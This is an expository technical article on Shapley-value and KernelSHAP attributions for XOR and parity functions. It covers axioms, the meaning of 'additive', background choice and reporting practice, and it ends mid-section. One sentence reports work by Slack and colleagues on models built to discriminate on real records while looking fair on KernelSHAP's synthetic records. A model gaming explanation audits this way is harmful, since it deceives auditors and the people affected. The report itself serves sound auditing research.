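# Shapley-value and KernelSHAP attributions when inputs interact as in XOR

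## What Shapley attributions compute, and what "additive" means

Shapley-value attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input a number, called its attribution. The attributions add up to the difference between the output and a reference level. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the underlying rule in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that six existing explanation methods share one form and named its own version SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). It also proposed KernelSHAP, an estimator that works with any model because it needs only the model's outputs.

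The A in SHAP stands for "additive", a word that causes confusion. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, tested explanation tools on neural networks that had learned logical formulas. KernelSHAP and a second Shapley estimator did worse on formulas that could contain XOR. XOR (exclusive or) outputs 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, and its extension to n bits, parity, outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. They attribute the worse results to both tools approximating the *additive* contribution of each input, which they consider valid for formulas with only AND and OR but problematic for formulas with XOR. People often put this more bluntly and say that Shapley values assume additive contributions. Whether that is true depends on which of three meanings "additive" has, and the calculation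 is needed to tell them apart.

### From a model to a game

Cooperative game theory starts with a set of players and a rule for what any group of them can earn together. In attribution the players are the inputs. Take a model *f* with *n* inputs, and the particular input values *x* whose output needs explaining. A coalition *S* is a subset of the inputs that keep their actual values while stand-in values replace the rest. The game *v* assigns to each coalition the output that the model then produces. With one fixed baseline *x′* as the stand-in, the game is

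$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S}),$$

where $\bar S$ means the inputs outside *S*. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this the single-reference value. Other games average the output over a whole distribution of stand-ins. Sarpong and Commey consider the choice of game often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution, and under XOR it can decide whether an input gets zero.

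When input *i* joins coalition *S*, the output changes by *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*), the marginal contribution of *i* to *S*. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, note that this difference typically depends on which players are already there, so there is usually no single amount to call "the" contribution of an input. Shapley's way out is an average. Let the inputs join one at a time in some order, record the change when *i* arrives, and repeat for all *n*! orders:

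$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v(P_{\pi,i}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_{\pi,i})\Big],$$

where $P_{\pi,i}$ is the set of inputs ahead of *i* in the order *π*.

Many orders put the same coalition ahead of *i*. The members of *S* can arrive in |*S*|! ways, and the inputs behind *i* in (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ways. Collecting those orders gives the subset form of the same number:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\Big].$$

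Here *N* is the set of all inputs. The weights for each coalition size add up to 1/*n*. With three inputs, an input's contribution has weight 1/3 when it joins the empty coalition, 1/6 when it joins either of the two one-member coalitions, and 1/3 when it joins the coalition of the other two inputs.

Shapley arrived at this average from a list of properties that a fair division ought to have, and proved that exactly one rule has them all. In the version that Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, give, the list has four axioms:

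- Efficiency: the attributions add up to *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅), the output with every input present minus the output with every input absent.
- Symmetry: two inputs that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them get the same attribution.
- Dummy: an input whose marginal contribution is zero in every coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if a game is the sum of two games, its attributions are the sums of theirs, and multiplying a game by a constant multiplies the attributions by it.

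Nothing in this list restricts *v*, so the theorem covers every game, however its inputs interact. The dummy axiom gives zero to an input that never changes *v*, but the converse doesn't hold, so an input with a zero attribution may still change *v* a great deal.

### Three games with two inputs

This example uses two bits, *a* and *b*, both equal to 1, and a baseline where both are 0. Two inputs can join in only two orders, so each Shapley value is the average of two marginal contributions. The table lists these marginal contributions for a weighted sum, for AND (which outputs 1 only when both bits are 1) and for XOR.

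| Function | v(∅) | v({a}) | v({b}) | v({a,b}) | a joins first | a joins after b | b joins first | b joins after a | Shapley values (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + 3b | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | (2, 3) |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | (0, 0) |

In the weighted sum, input *a* adds 2 whether or not *b* is present. Averaging doesn't change the contributions, so the Shapley values are the coefficients.

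Under AND, adding an input raises the output by 1 if the other input is already present and by 0 if it is not. The Shapley value averages these to 1/2, although the input never contributes that amount in either case. Splitting the credit equally is still defensible because the two inputs play the same role in the function.

Under XOR, each input raises the output when it joins first and lowers it by the same amount when it joins second. These effects average to zero, even though flipping either bit always flips the output and neither input is therefore a dummy. The axioms require both attributions to be zero because the output at (1,1) equals the output at the baseline, so the attributions must sum to zero by efficiency, and they must be equal by symmetry.

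### KernelSHAP's regression

KernelSHAP approaches the same numbers through curve fitting. Imagine replacing the game with a surrogate in which every input adds a fixed amount, whoever else is present:

$$u(S) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i.$$

The surrogate should stay as close to the real game as possible. KernelSHAP measures closeness by a weighted sum of squared errors over all coalitions except the empty one and the full one, and minimises

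$$\sum_{\emptyset\neq S\subsetneq N}\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}\Big(v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2$$

under two constraints, φ₀ = *v*(∅) and φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ = *v*(*N*). The surrogate therefore has to match the game exactly when all inputs are absent and when all are present. Lundberg and Lee express the constraints as infinite weights on those two coalitions. Elsewhere the weights favour very small and very large coalitions: with four inputs, each coalition of one or three members has weight 1/4, and each pair has weight 1/8.

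Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, the least-squares solution over all coalitions is exactly the Shapley value. Other weights generally give different results. The least-squares idea is older than their paper. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) traces it to Charnes and colleagues in 1988, and Lundberg and Lee say in a footnote that they came across an equivalent formulation from econometrics while preparing their paper.

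In all three small games, the regression recovers the Shapley values, but the surrogate reproduces the game exactly only for the weighted sum. With two inputs, only {*a*} and {*b*} enter the error sum, each with weight 1/2. For XOR, the constraints require φₐ + φ_b = 0, so we can write φₐ = *t* and φ_b = −*t*. The weighted error is ½(1 − *t*)² + ½(1 + *t*)² = 1 + *t*², which is smallest at *t* = 0. Both attributions are therefore 0, matching the Shapley values. An error of 1 remains because the surrogate predicts 0 for each input on its own, where the game's value is 1. For AND, the same calculation gives (1/2, 1/2) with an error of 1/4. For 2*a* + 3*b*, it gives (2, 3) with no error.

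Computing these attributions exactly requires the value of every coalition. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ coalitions, which is over a million for twenty inputs. In practice, KernelSHAP therefore fits the regression to a sample of coalitions, which introduces sampling error.

### Three meanings of "additive"

In the name SHAP, "additive" describes the form of the explanation. Lundberg and Lee define an *additive feature attribution method* as one whose explanation model is a linear function of zeros and ones, where a one marks an input as present. Shapley attributions have this form for any model, and by the efficiency axiom, they and the base value sum to the model's output. For XOR at (1,1), the base value and both attributions are 0, so they sum to the output, 0.

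The linearity axiom, which many authors call additivity, requires the attributions for a weighted sum of games to equal the same weighted sum of each game's attributions. For example, XOR on bits equals *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, where the product *ab* is AND. The game for *a* alone has attributions (1, 0), the game for *b* alone has (0, 1), and −2 times the AND game has (−1, −1). These add up to (0, 0), which are the attributions for XOR. The calculation does not require *a* and *b* to act independently.

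Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, think the linearity axiom deserves more suspicion than it gets. They cite game theorists who call it "mathematically convenient", and they construct a rival rule without it, which gives dummy inputs nothing and divides the total equally among the others. Applied to 2*a* + 3*b*, the rival rule gives each input 2.5, which poorly describes a sum with unequal coefficients. So linearity is useful when the model is a sum. Kumar and colleagues doubt that it is as useful for other models, and their example is a product of *d* independent inputs that each average zero. If the game averages over the absent inputs, every coalition except the full one is worth 0, and each input receives *f*(*x*)/*d* however large or small its own value is.

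When people say that Shapley values "assume" additivity, they usually mean additivity of the game itself. A game is additive if each input adds the same amount to every coalition it joins, so that *v*(*S*) = *v*(∅) + Σ *cᵢ* over the members of *S*. Covert and Lee mention the older term for such games, "inessential". *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses "additive function" to mean a sum of functions of one input each. With a fixed baseline, such a function always produces an additive game.

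Whatever keeps a game from being additive is interaction, and inclusion-exclusion isolates it. For a set of inputs *S*, define

$$m(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T).$$

For a pair this comes to *v*({*a*,*b*}) − *v*({*a*}) − *v*({*b*}) + *v*(∅), the part of the joint effect that the separate effects do not account for. With *k* inputs in *S*, *m*(*S*) is an interaction of order *k*. The value of any coalition is the sum of *m*(*T*) over all its subsets *T*, and a game is additive exactly when *m* vanishes for every set of two or more inputs. Enouen and Liu use the same terms to write the Shapley value in what they regard as its more intuitive form:

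$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\ni i}\frac{m(S)}{|S|}.$$

The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among the inputs that take part in it. In the weighted sum, the interaction *m*({*a*,*b*}) is 5 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 0. Under AND it is 1, and each input receives half. Under XOR, each input has an effect of +1 by itself, and the pair has an interaction of 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. Each input's half of the interaction cancels its individual effect, so its attribution is 1 − 2/2 = 0.

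Shapley values lose information about interactions, as a comparison of AND with OR, which outputs 1 when at least one bit is 1, shows. At (1,1), both functions have Shapley values (1/2, 1/2). But the interaction is −1 under OR, because the second input to join adds nothing, and +1 under AND, because neither input adds anything without the other. The game ½*a* + ½*b*, which has no interaction, also gets (1/2, 1/2). *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that individual Shapley values can't be used to assess such synergies or redundancies. Enouen and Liu give a stronger, formal version for games that average over absent inputs conditionally on the present ones. They show that SHAP can succeed on every hypothesis about a class of models if and only if the class is free of interactions.

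### Where the common sentence is right

The Shapley formula, Shapley's uniqueness theorem and the equivalence with KernelSHAP's regression hold for every game, so the definition of Shapley values does not assume that contributions are additive. "Additive" describes the form of the surrogate, which can be fitted to a non-additive game just as a straight line can be fitted to a curve.

Someone who reads "+0.3 for age" tends to conclude that age adds 0.3 to the score, and perhaps that a somewhat older patient would get a higher one. Günther and colleagues construct a medical diagnosis example where this goes wrong. Across a patient's nearest neighbours in the data, the SHAP value for age rises with age, but when they vary only that patient's age and hold everything else fixed, the predicted risk falls. The attributions still sum correctly. Changing age may also change the attributions of other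 inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, and a plot for age alone leaves that out. If the model is additive, each input's attribution depends only on that input, so the plot does show how the prediction changes with age. Günther and colleagues do not expect real models to be additive, and propose checking whether a model is close to additive near the patient. That seems sensible, because this reading of the attributions depends on additivity, which can be tested.

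### Non-additive and non-monotonic

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues instead locate the problem at the boundary between monotonic and non-monotonic formulas. A game is non-monotonic if some input raises the output when it joins one coalition and lowers it when it joins another. Such a game cannot be additive, because in an additive game each input always adds the same amount. But a non-additive game can be monotonic. AND is an example, because an input adds 0 or 1 depending on the coalition it joins, and never lowers the output.

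Many such games also exist outside logic. Mayer and Wüthrich use one with four inputs and the value exp(*s*) − 1, where *s* is the sum of the fixed coefficients of the inputs present. The coefficients are −0.5, 0.1, 0.8 and −0.2. The third input's contribution ranges from about 0.61 to about 1.35, depending on which inputs are already present. The game is therefore far from additive, but this contribution is always positive, and the input's Shapley value of about 0.94 falls within that range.

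Under the strict meaning of "additive", Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues are mistaken to treat additivity as a valid assumption for formulas with AND and OR. But in a monotonic game, a zero attribution does identify a dummy input, and the sign of an attribution is the direction in which the input pushes the output. Every marginal contribution enters the Shapley average with a positive weight, so if none of an input's contributions is negative, the average can be zero only if all of them are zero. Neither guarantee holds for XOR, which is a better reason than additivity for drawing the boundary where Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues do.

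The terms "non-monotonic" and "monotonicity" can mislead here. The non-monotonic formulas of Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues may contain NOT as well as XOR, but NOT alone reverses an input's direction without making it depend on the other inputs. In "*a* and not *b*", *a* can only raise the output and *b* can only lower it. The direction depends on the other input only in a combination such as "*a* and not *b*, or *b* and not *a*", which is XOR written out. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016) uses "monotonicity" for an axiom about pairs of models. If an input contributes at least as much in one model as in another, whatever other inputs are present, its attribution in the first must be at least as large. Their 2017 paper calls the same requirement "consistency". Shapley values satisfy it for every model, including XOR.

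Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues also conclude from the changing sign that Shapley estimates become highly sensitive to how one samples. This is a claim about computation, and it needs its own evidence. In the two-input XOR game, the exact attribution of *a* is 0, but an estimator that draws a single joining order will report +1 for the input that came first and −1 for the other. Better sampling can correct that error, but it can't make the exact value of 0 a measure of how much *a* matters. Anyone who computes or judges such attributions therefore has to ask separately what the exact value shows about the model and how close the estimate is to that value.

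## Choosing what stands in for an absent input

Every game depends on the values that stand in for absent inputs. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, write out the three usual rules for choosing them. With *b* for a fixed record and *X* for a random record from the data, they are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{baseline:}\quad & v(S)=f(x_S,\,b_{\bar S})\\
\text{marginal:}\quad & v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\big]\\
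\text{conditional:}\quad & v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The baseline rule gives the fixed-baseline game used so far. The marginal rule, which many papers call interventional, takes values for the absent inputs from many records in turn and averages the outputs. The conditional rule averages only over records that share *x*'s values on the inputs in *S*. If the inputs are independent, the marginal and conditional rules give the same game.

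### The case for and against each rule

Baseline replacement takes little compute, since each coalition needs only one run of the model, and it is easy to interpret when there is an obvious point of comparison. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) divides a learning algorithm's performance among its hyperparameters, the settings that a developer fixes before training. Software libraries come with default settings, so a developer might really want to know how much each change from the default helped. Loan applicants and patients have no default record, and a record of all zeros or the average record may not describe anyone.

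Sarpong and Commey use the product *x*₁*x*₂ at (1,1), the earlier AND example, to show how much attributions depend on the baseline. Moving the baseline from (0,0) to (1,0) gives all the credit to *x*₂, because *x*₁ already has its baseline value. They don't consider this an error, since each baseline defines a different comparison, but they do fault researchers who leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the one true attribution.

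Marginal replacement averages the comparison over a population and always gives zero to an input the model never uses. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) gives the example *f*(*X*₁, *X*₂) = *X*₁. The marginal rule gives *X*₂ no credit, while the conditional rule gives it some if it is correlated with *X*₁. An exact copy would get half, because knowing *X*₂ would be as good as knowing *X*₁. Kumar and colleagues describe a dispute over whether this is a flaw. Someone checking a lending model for proxies, such as a neighbourhood that stands in for race, may want to see that credit, but someone debugging the model probably doesn't, because changing *X*₂ alone can't change the output.

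Marginal values can also be read causally, as describing what the model would output if someone set its inputs by hand. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) credits this reading to Janzing and colleagues. It covers only causation inside the model, so entering a higher income for a person shows how the output changes, but not what would happen if that person earned more.

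The marginal rule is flawed because it combines values that never occur together. Kumar and colleagues take a model with inputs *X*₁, *X*₂ and *X*₃ = *X*₁*X*₂. To value the coalition of the first two, the rule keeps *x*₁ and *x*₂ and takes *X*₃ from other records, where it almost never equals *x*₁*x*₂. The model was not trained on such records, but its outputs on them still affect the attributions. In 2020, Slack and colleagues exploited this flaw by building models that discriminate on real records but behave differently on the artificial ones KernelSHAP creates, so that the explanations look fair.

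Conditional replacement avoids impossible records but creates a second modelling problem. Kumar and colleagues point out that an exact calculation needs a separate distribution for each of the 2ᵈ coalitions of *d* inputs. In practice, analysts have to estimate these distributions. *shapr* (2025) presents an R and Python package for doing so, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses models pretrained on many other tables. Errors in these estimates pass into the attributions, where a reader cannot spot them. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two rules a catch-22.

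Papers and software are also inconsistent about which rule they use. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation, but KernelSHAP assumes that the inputs are independent and draws the absent ones without regard to those present. Kumar and colleagues therefore class it as a marginal method, and its users get marginal values even if they cite the conditional definition. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* calls the conditional rule standard in the field, while *shapr* notes that the marginal rule remains widely used because it is simpler and has convenient software. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, an exact algorithm for tree-based models, also default to the marginal rule, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*.

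### XOR under a baseline and under a background

With the baseline (0,0), both bits get an attribution of 0 for XOR at (1,1), as in the earlier table. At (1,0) the attributions are (1, 0). Bit *b* already has its baseline value, so adding it changes nothing and *a* is credited with the whole output, even though flipping *b* would also flip the output. Changing the baseline to (1,1) changes the attributions at (1,0) to (0, 1).

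For the marginal rule there is a shortcut. The marginal game is an average of baseline games, one for each background record, so by the linearity axiom its Shapley values are the average of theirs. Two bits allow only four different records:

| Background record | Share if the bits are independent | Attributions (a, b) at input (1,0) | Attributions (a, b) at input (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (1−p)² | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
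| (0,1) | p(1−p) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| (1,0) | p(1−p) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |
| (1,1) | p² | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

Here *p* is the probability that a bit is 1. A bit gets credit only from records that differ from the input in that bit and no other. If both bits differ, their effects cancel, and if neither does, there is nothing to divide. Weighting each row by its share gives

$$\phi(1,0)=\big((1-p)^2,\;p^2\big),\qquad \phi(1,1)=\big(-p(1-p),\;-p(1-p)\big).$$

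A uniform background has *p* = 1/2, so the input (1,0) gets attributions (1/4, 1/4) and (1,1) gets (−1/4, −1/4). As *p* goes to 0, the background reduces to the single baseline (0,0).

In between, the results can be lopsided. With *p* = 0.1, the input (1,0) gets 0.81 for *a* and 0.01 for *b*, although flipping either bit flips the output. The attributions differ because a 1 is rare in this background and a 0 is common, so many records differ from the input in *a* alone and hardly any in *b* alone. The 0.01 is an average of two larger effects with opposite signs. Adding *b* first lowers the expected output from 0.18 to 0.10, because XOR with *b* = 0 returns *a*, which is usually 0. Adding *b* after *a* raises it from 0.90 to 1.

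The background also determines whether the game is non-monotonic. At (1,1) with *p* = 0.1, each bit adds 0.72 to the expected output when it joins first and subtracts 0.90 when it joins second. With the uniform background, the first bit to join leaves the expected output at 1/2 and only the second changes it. No contribution changes sign, so this game is monotonic even though the XOR function is not.

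### An "unassigned" value

Another option is to give the model a third value that means "unknown". Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues do this in their benchmark with strong Kleene logic, where a variable can be true, false or unassigned. A formula can still be true or false when some variables are unassigned, as long as the others determine the result. For example, "false and unassigned" is false, because no value of the second variable could make it true. XOR with an unassigned bit is always unassigned, because changing either bit changes the result.

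A game needs numbers, so let an unassigned output count as *u*. Then

$$v(\emptyset)=v(\{a\})=v(\{b\})=u,\qquad v(\{a,b\})=f(x).$$

Only the full coalition changes the value, so each bit gets (*f*(*x*) − *u*)/2 and the sign changes disappear. If *u* = 1/2, each bit gets 1/4 at (1,0) and −1/4 at (1,1), the same as with a uniform background.

The Kleene game with *u* = 1/2 matches a uniform background for XOR, but not for AND. For AND at (0,1), the Kleene game gives (−1/2, 0), attributing the whole change to the bit that determines the output, whereas a uniform background gives (−3/8, 1/8). The reference is also still arbitrary, because *u* must be chosen. For XOR with *u* = 0, both bits at (1,1) are dummies and get zero, while at (1,0) they get 1/2 each. If a neural network hasn't seen the code for "unassigned" in training, that code is just another baseline far from the data.

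### When the bits are correlated

Suppose *b* is 1 only when *a* is 1. Half of all records are (0,0), 20% are (1,0) and 30% are (1,1). The input to explain is (1,1), where XOR is 0. The average output is 0.2.

The marginal values follow from the same row-by-row argument, using the records' actual shares instead of the shares under independence. The (1,0) records, which make up 20% of the data, are the only ones that differ from the input in *b* alone. No record differs in *a* alone, because (0,1) never occurs. The attributions are therefore (0, −0.2).

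Under the conditional rule, *v*({*a*}) is the average output among records with *a* = 1, which is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. All records with *b* = 1 also have *a* = 1, so their output is 0 and *v*({*b*}) = 0. Bit *a* adds 0.2 when it joins first and 0 when it joins second, so its attribution is 0.1. Bit *b* subtracts 0.2 when it joins first and 0.4 when it joins second, so its attribution is −0.3. The positive value for *a* makes sense as a measure of information. Only records with *a* = 1 produce an output of 1, so learning that *a* = 1 raises the expected output.

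If the formula is "*a* and not *b*" instead of XOR, the output changes only at (0,1). That input never occurs in this population, so no record can be used to distinguish the two formulas. The conditional attributions stay at (0.1, −0.3), but the marginal ones move from (0, −0.2) to (0.25, −0.45), because the marginal rule runs the model at (0,1) whenever it keeps *b* = 1 and takes *a* from a (0,0) record. The difference is useful to someone who wants to know which function the network computes, but is noise to someone who wants to know how it treats the people in the data.

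Different games can give the same attributions. For example, if two fair bits agree in 90% of records and the input is again (1,1), both rules give −0.05 to each bit. This is the average of +0.4 and −0.5 under the marginal rule, and of 0 and −0.1 under the conditional rule. An estimator that samples these contributions therefore needs many more samples in the marginal game to reach the same accuracy.

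The word "marginal" is also ambiguous. KernelSHAP takes all the absent inputs from the same record, which keeps the correlations among them. Quantitative Input Influence, an older method that Kumar and colleagues compare with it, draws each absent input separately. For the same two bits, drawing separately raises the average output with everything absent from 0.1 to 0.5, and the attributions become −0.25 each.

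Conditional values also depend on which columns count as inputs. Kumar and colleagues derive general formulas for a dataset that contains a column twice, and these apply easily to XOR. With two independent fair bits at (1,0), each gets 1/4. Adding a column *c* that copies *b* and that the model ignores changes these values. The expected output now rises by 1/2 once *a* and either *b* or *c* are known. Bit *a* causes this rise whenever it arrives after at least one of the other two, in two-thirds of the orders, so it gets 1/3. Bit *b* causes it only when it arrives after *a* and before *c*, in one order out of six, so it gets 1/12, as does *c*. The marginal rule would leave the values at 1/4, 1/4 and 0. Kumar and colleagues worry about the effect on fairness audits. If *b* is a sensitive attribute and *c* its harmless-looking twin, two auditors could report different figures for the same model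 because they listed different columns.

### Choosing and disclosing a background

In a marginal analysis, the background is a comparison group, so the natural choice is the group the analyst wants to compare against. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses only harmless traffic from the training data as its background, so its attributions contrast a suspicious record with ordinary ones. It also repairs KernelSHAP's mixed records before they reach the model, changing them until they pass a set of validity checks. This rules out some impossible records without estimating every conditional distribution.

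*Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) tailors the background further by selecting the records most similar to each anomaly. This should reduce implausible mixtures. But as the table for XOR shows, records identical to the input contribute nothing, so with a background of near neighbours, features whose values the neighbours share with the anomaly receive no attribution.

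According to *RelShap* (2026), it should make little difference whether the background comes from the training data or from all the data, as long as the two have the same distribution. But a heavily skewed or deliberately manipulated background can distort the explanation substantially.

Most users take a random sample of records as the background, and the attributions depend on which records are drawn. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats the background as part of the quantity to be estimated. Hwang and colleagues drew five backgrounds of 100 records each, a size common in SHAP's tutorials, and found that the top-ranked inputs often changed between runs on the same model and case. In one example from a German credit dataset, two runs shared none of their top three inputs. Some of this variation comes from the random choice of coalitions, which they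 could not fully control in the same runs.

With XOR, sampling variation in the background could by itself change which input gets the larger attribution. If the bits are fair and the background is the whole population, *a* and *b* get equal attributions at (1,0). In a background sample of 100 records, each bit could easily be 1 in only 45% of them, and *a* then gets about 0.30 and *b* about 0.20. If each bit is 1 in 55% of the records, *b* gets the larger attribution.

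A common remedy is K-means, which condenses the data into a few weighted cluster centres. Hwang and colleagues found that it makes reruns more alike, but that the results can be far from those for the full training data because the condensed background defines a different game. Larger samples are safer but take more computing. *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (2026), a study of unwanted signal in a Hubble Space Telescope camera, is a good example of how to report the choice of background. It names the algorithm and the software function, gives the background as 250 random observations, and reports that a larger background took more computing without making the results more reliable.

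Advice on which rule to use still conflicts. For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend marginal TreeSHAP values as the default, with a discussion of conditional values when the correlation is structural, as when one column is a function of another. *shapr* leans toward conditional values and warns that marginal ones mislead when inputs depend strongly on each other. The correlated bits suggest that the marginal rule suits questions about the function, while the conditional rule suits questions about what the inputs reveal in the population, provided that the analyst can defend the second model.

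There is more agreement on disclosure. Sarpong and Commey's checklist asks authors to name the replacement rule, the baseline or reference distribution with the number of samples from it, and the failures known to affect their setting. They offer it as a proposal, and no body has adopted it as a standard. For inputs that may interact as in XOR, a few steps cover most of what a reader needs:

1. State the background before giving any attribution: the rule, the population, how many records and how they were chosen. For a marginal analysis, add whether absent inputs come from the same record or separately.
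2. Recompute with a second background that someone could reasonably have chosen instead. It should contain records that differ from the case in single inputs. At (1,1) the baselines (0,0) and (1,1) both give XOR attributions of zero, so their agreement is worthless.
3. Keep the model output and the coalitions the same in both runs, or compute both exactly if there are few inputs. Otherwise sampling error can pass for an effect of the background.
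4. Report both sets of numbers if a sign or the ranking changes, along with the comparison that each background makes. For XOR at (1,0), that would mean printing (0.81, 0.01) for a background where ones are rare next to (0.25, 0.25) for a uniform one. A reader who sees only the first pair could easily conclude that *b* hardly matters.

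## Reading exact values when the function is XOR

When an analyst computes the value of every coalition, the attributions contain no sampling error, so any mistake in reading them comes from what the Shapley value measures. Parity is a good function for studying such mistakes because we already know that flipping any single bit flips the output, whatever the other bits are.

### Parity with n bits

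Take *n* bits that all equal 1, and a baseline of all zeros. A coalition of *k* bits produces an input with *k* ones, so *v*(*S*) is 1 when |*S*| is odd and 0 when it is even. A bit that joins an even-sized coalition raises the output by 1, and a bit that joins an odd-sized coalition lowers it by 1. Every marginal contribution is therefore +1 or −1. The Shapley weights for each coalition size add up to 1/*n*, and the sizes run from 0 to *n* − 1, which gives

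$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}(-1)^k=\begin{cases}0 & n\text{ even}\\[2pt] 1/n & n\text{ odd.}\end{cases}$$

Efficiency and symmetry give the same result without the sum, because the *n* interchangeable bits must have equal attributions that add up to 0 or 1. Going from five bits to six changes every attribution from 0.2 to 0, even though flipping any one bit still flips the output.

These small Shapley values are sums of large interactions that mostly cancel. For parity, the interaction among the bits in *S* is *m*(*S*) = (−2)^(|*S*|−1), so the interaction among all five bits of a five-bit parity is 16. One bit's shares, grouped by interaction size from one to five, add up to 1 − 4 + 8 − 8 + 3.2 = 0.2.

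Input bits that are 0 already have their baseline value, so they are dummies in this game. The remaining *k* ones form a *k*-bit parity game. In a ten-bit input with three ones, each of the three has an attribution of 1/3 and the other seven have 0. If the input has four ones, all ten attributions are 0.

A uniform background, where every combination of bits is equally likely, removes the sign changes. Any coalition short of the full one leaves at least one bit random, and the average output is then 1/2 whatever the other bits are. Only the last bit to join changes the value, from 1/2 to *f*(*x*), and each bit comes last in one order out of *n*:

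$$\phi_i=\frac{f(x)-\tfrac12}{n}=\pm\frac{1}{2n}.$$

XOR is the product example of Kumar and colleagues in another notation. Coding the two values of each bit as +1 and −1 turns parity into a product of inputs that average zero, apart from a constant and a scale factor.

Zero attributions under the all-zeros baseline affect explanations of single predictions more than summaries. Averaged over all 2ⁿ inputs, each bit's attribution is 1/(2*n*), the same size as under the uniform background. A plot of average attributions for a whole dataset would show that all the bits take part, even though the explanation of one prediction might contain only zeros.

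### Attribution and the effect of a flip

Kumar and colleagues start from a case where Shapley values can be used to predict the effect of changing an input. In a linear model with independent inputs, input *i* contributes βᵢ(*x*ᵢ − E[*X*ᵢ]) to every coalition, where βᵢ is its coefficient. Someone who knows the input's average can recover the coefficient from the attribution and calculate the effect of any change to that input.

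They argue that for non-additive models, the attributions are about as uninformative on this point as their rival rule of equal shares is for linear ones. Changing one input to its reference value while leaving the others as they are corresponds to a single marginal contribution, *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* \ {*i*}). The Shapley value averages this with contributions to smaller coalitions, where other inputs have also been replaced. In a linear model all of these contributions are equal, so averaging doesn't change the result. Under parity they differ, as the table shows for an input of all ones.

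| Bits | Output | Attribution per bit, all-zeros baseline | Attribution per bit, uniform background | Output minus output after flipping one bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1/8 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | −1/20 | −1 |

The uniform background gets the sign right in every row and correctly gives the bits equal attributions. But the attributions shrink as bits are added, even though flipping a bit still changes the output by 1. A reader who ignores small attributions would discard all ten bits in the last row. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of eligibility rules for clinical trials that read attributions this way. The study concluded that rules with Shapley values near zero "had no effect" on the hazard ratio, a measure of how a treatment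 changes survival.

Ranking inputs by attribution size can also mislead. If we add 0.2*c* to the ten-bit parity, where *c* is an independent fair bit, then by the linearity axiom *c* has an attribution of size 0.1 under a uniform background, twice that of any parity bit. But flipping *c* changes the output by 0.2, while flipping a parity bit changes it by 1, so someone using the ranking to choose which input to change would start with the least effective one.

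An attribution can mislead about the effect of changing an input even without interaction. Kumar and colleagues give a model with one input, *f*(*x*) = 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* follows a standard normal distribution. The average output is 0, so a person with *x* = 1 has an attribution of 2. Since 1 is above average and the attribution is positive, that person might try to raise *x* further, but *f* is already at its maximum. The attribution misleads here because *f* is curved. Functions of bits don't have this problem, because each bit has only one other value, so interaction is the remaining cause.

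### When irrelevant inputs outrank relevant ones

Attributions can also be judged against logical rules. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a set of inputs sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any member would make it insufficient. An input is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and *irrelevant* otherwise. Their standard is that an input should get zero exactly when it is irrelevant. They compute the Shapley values under a uniform background.

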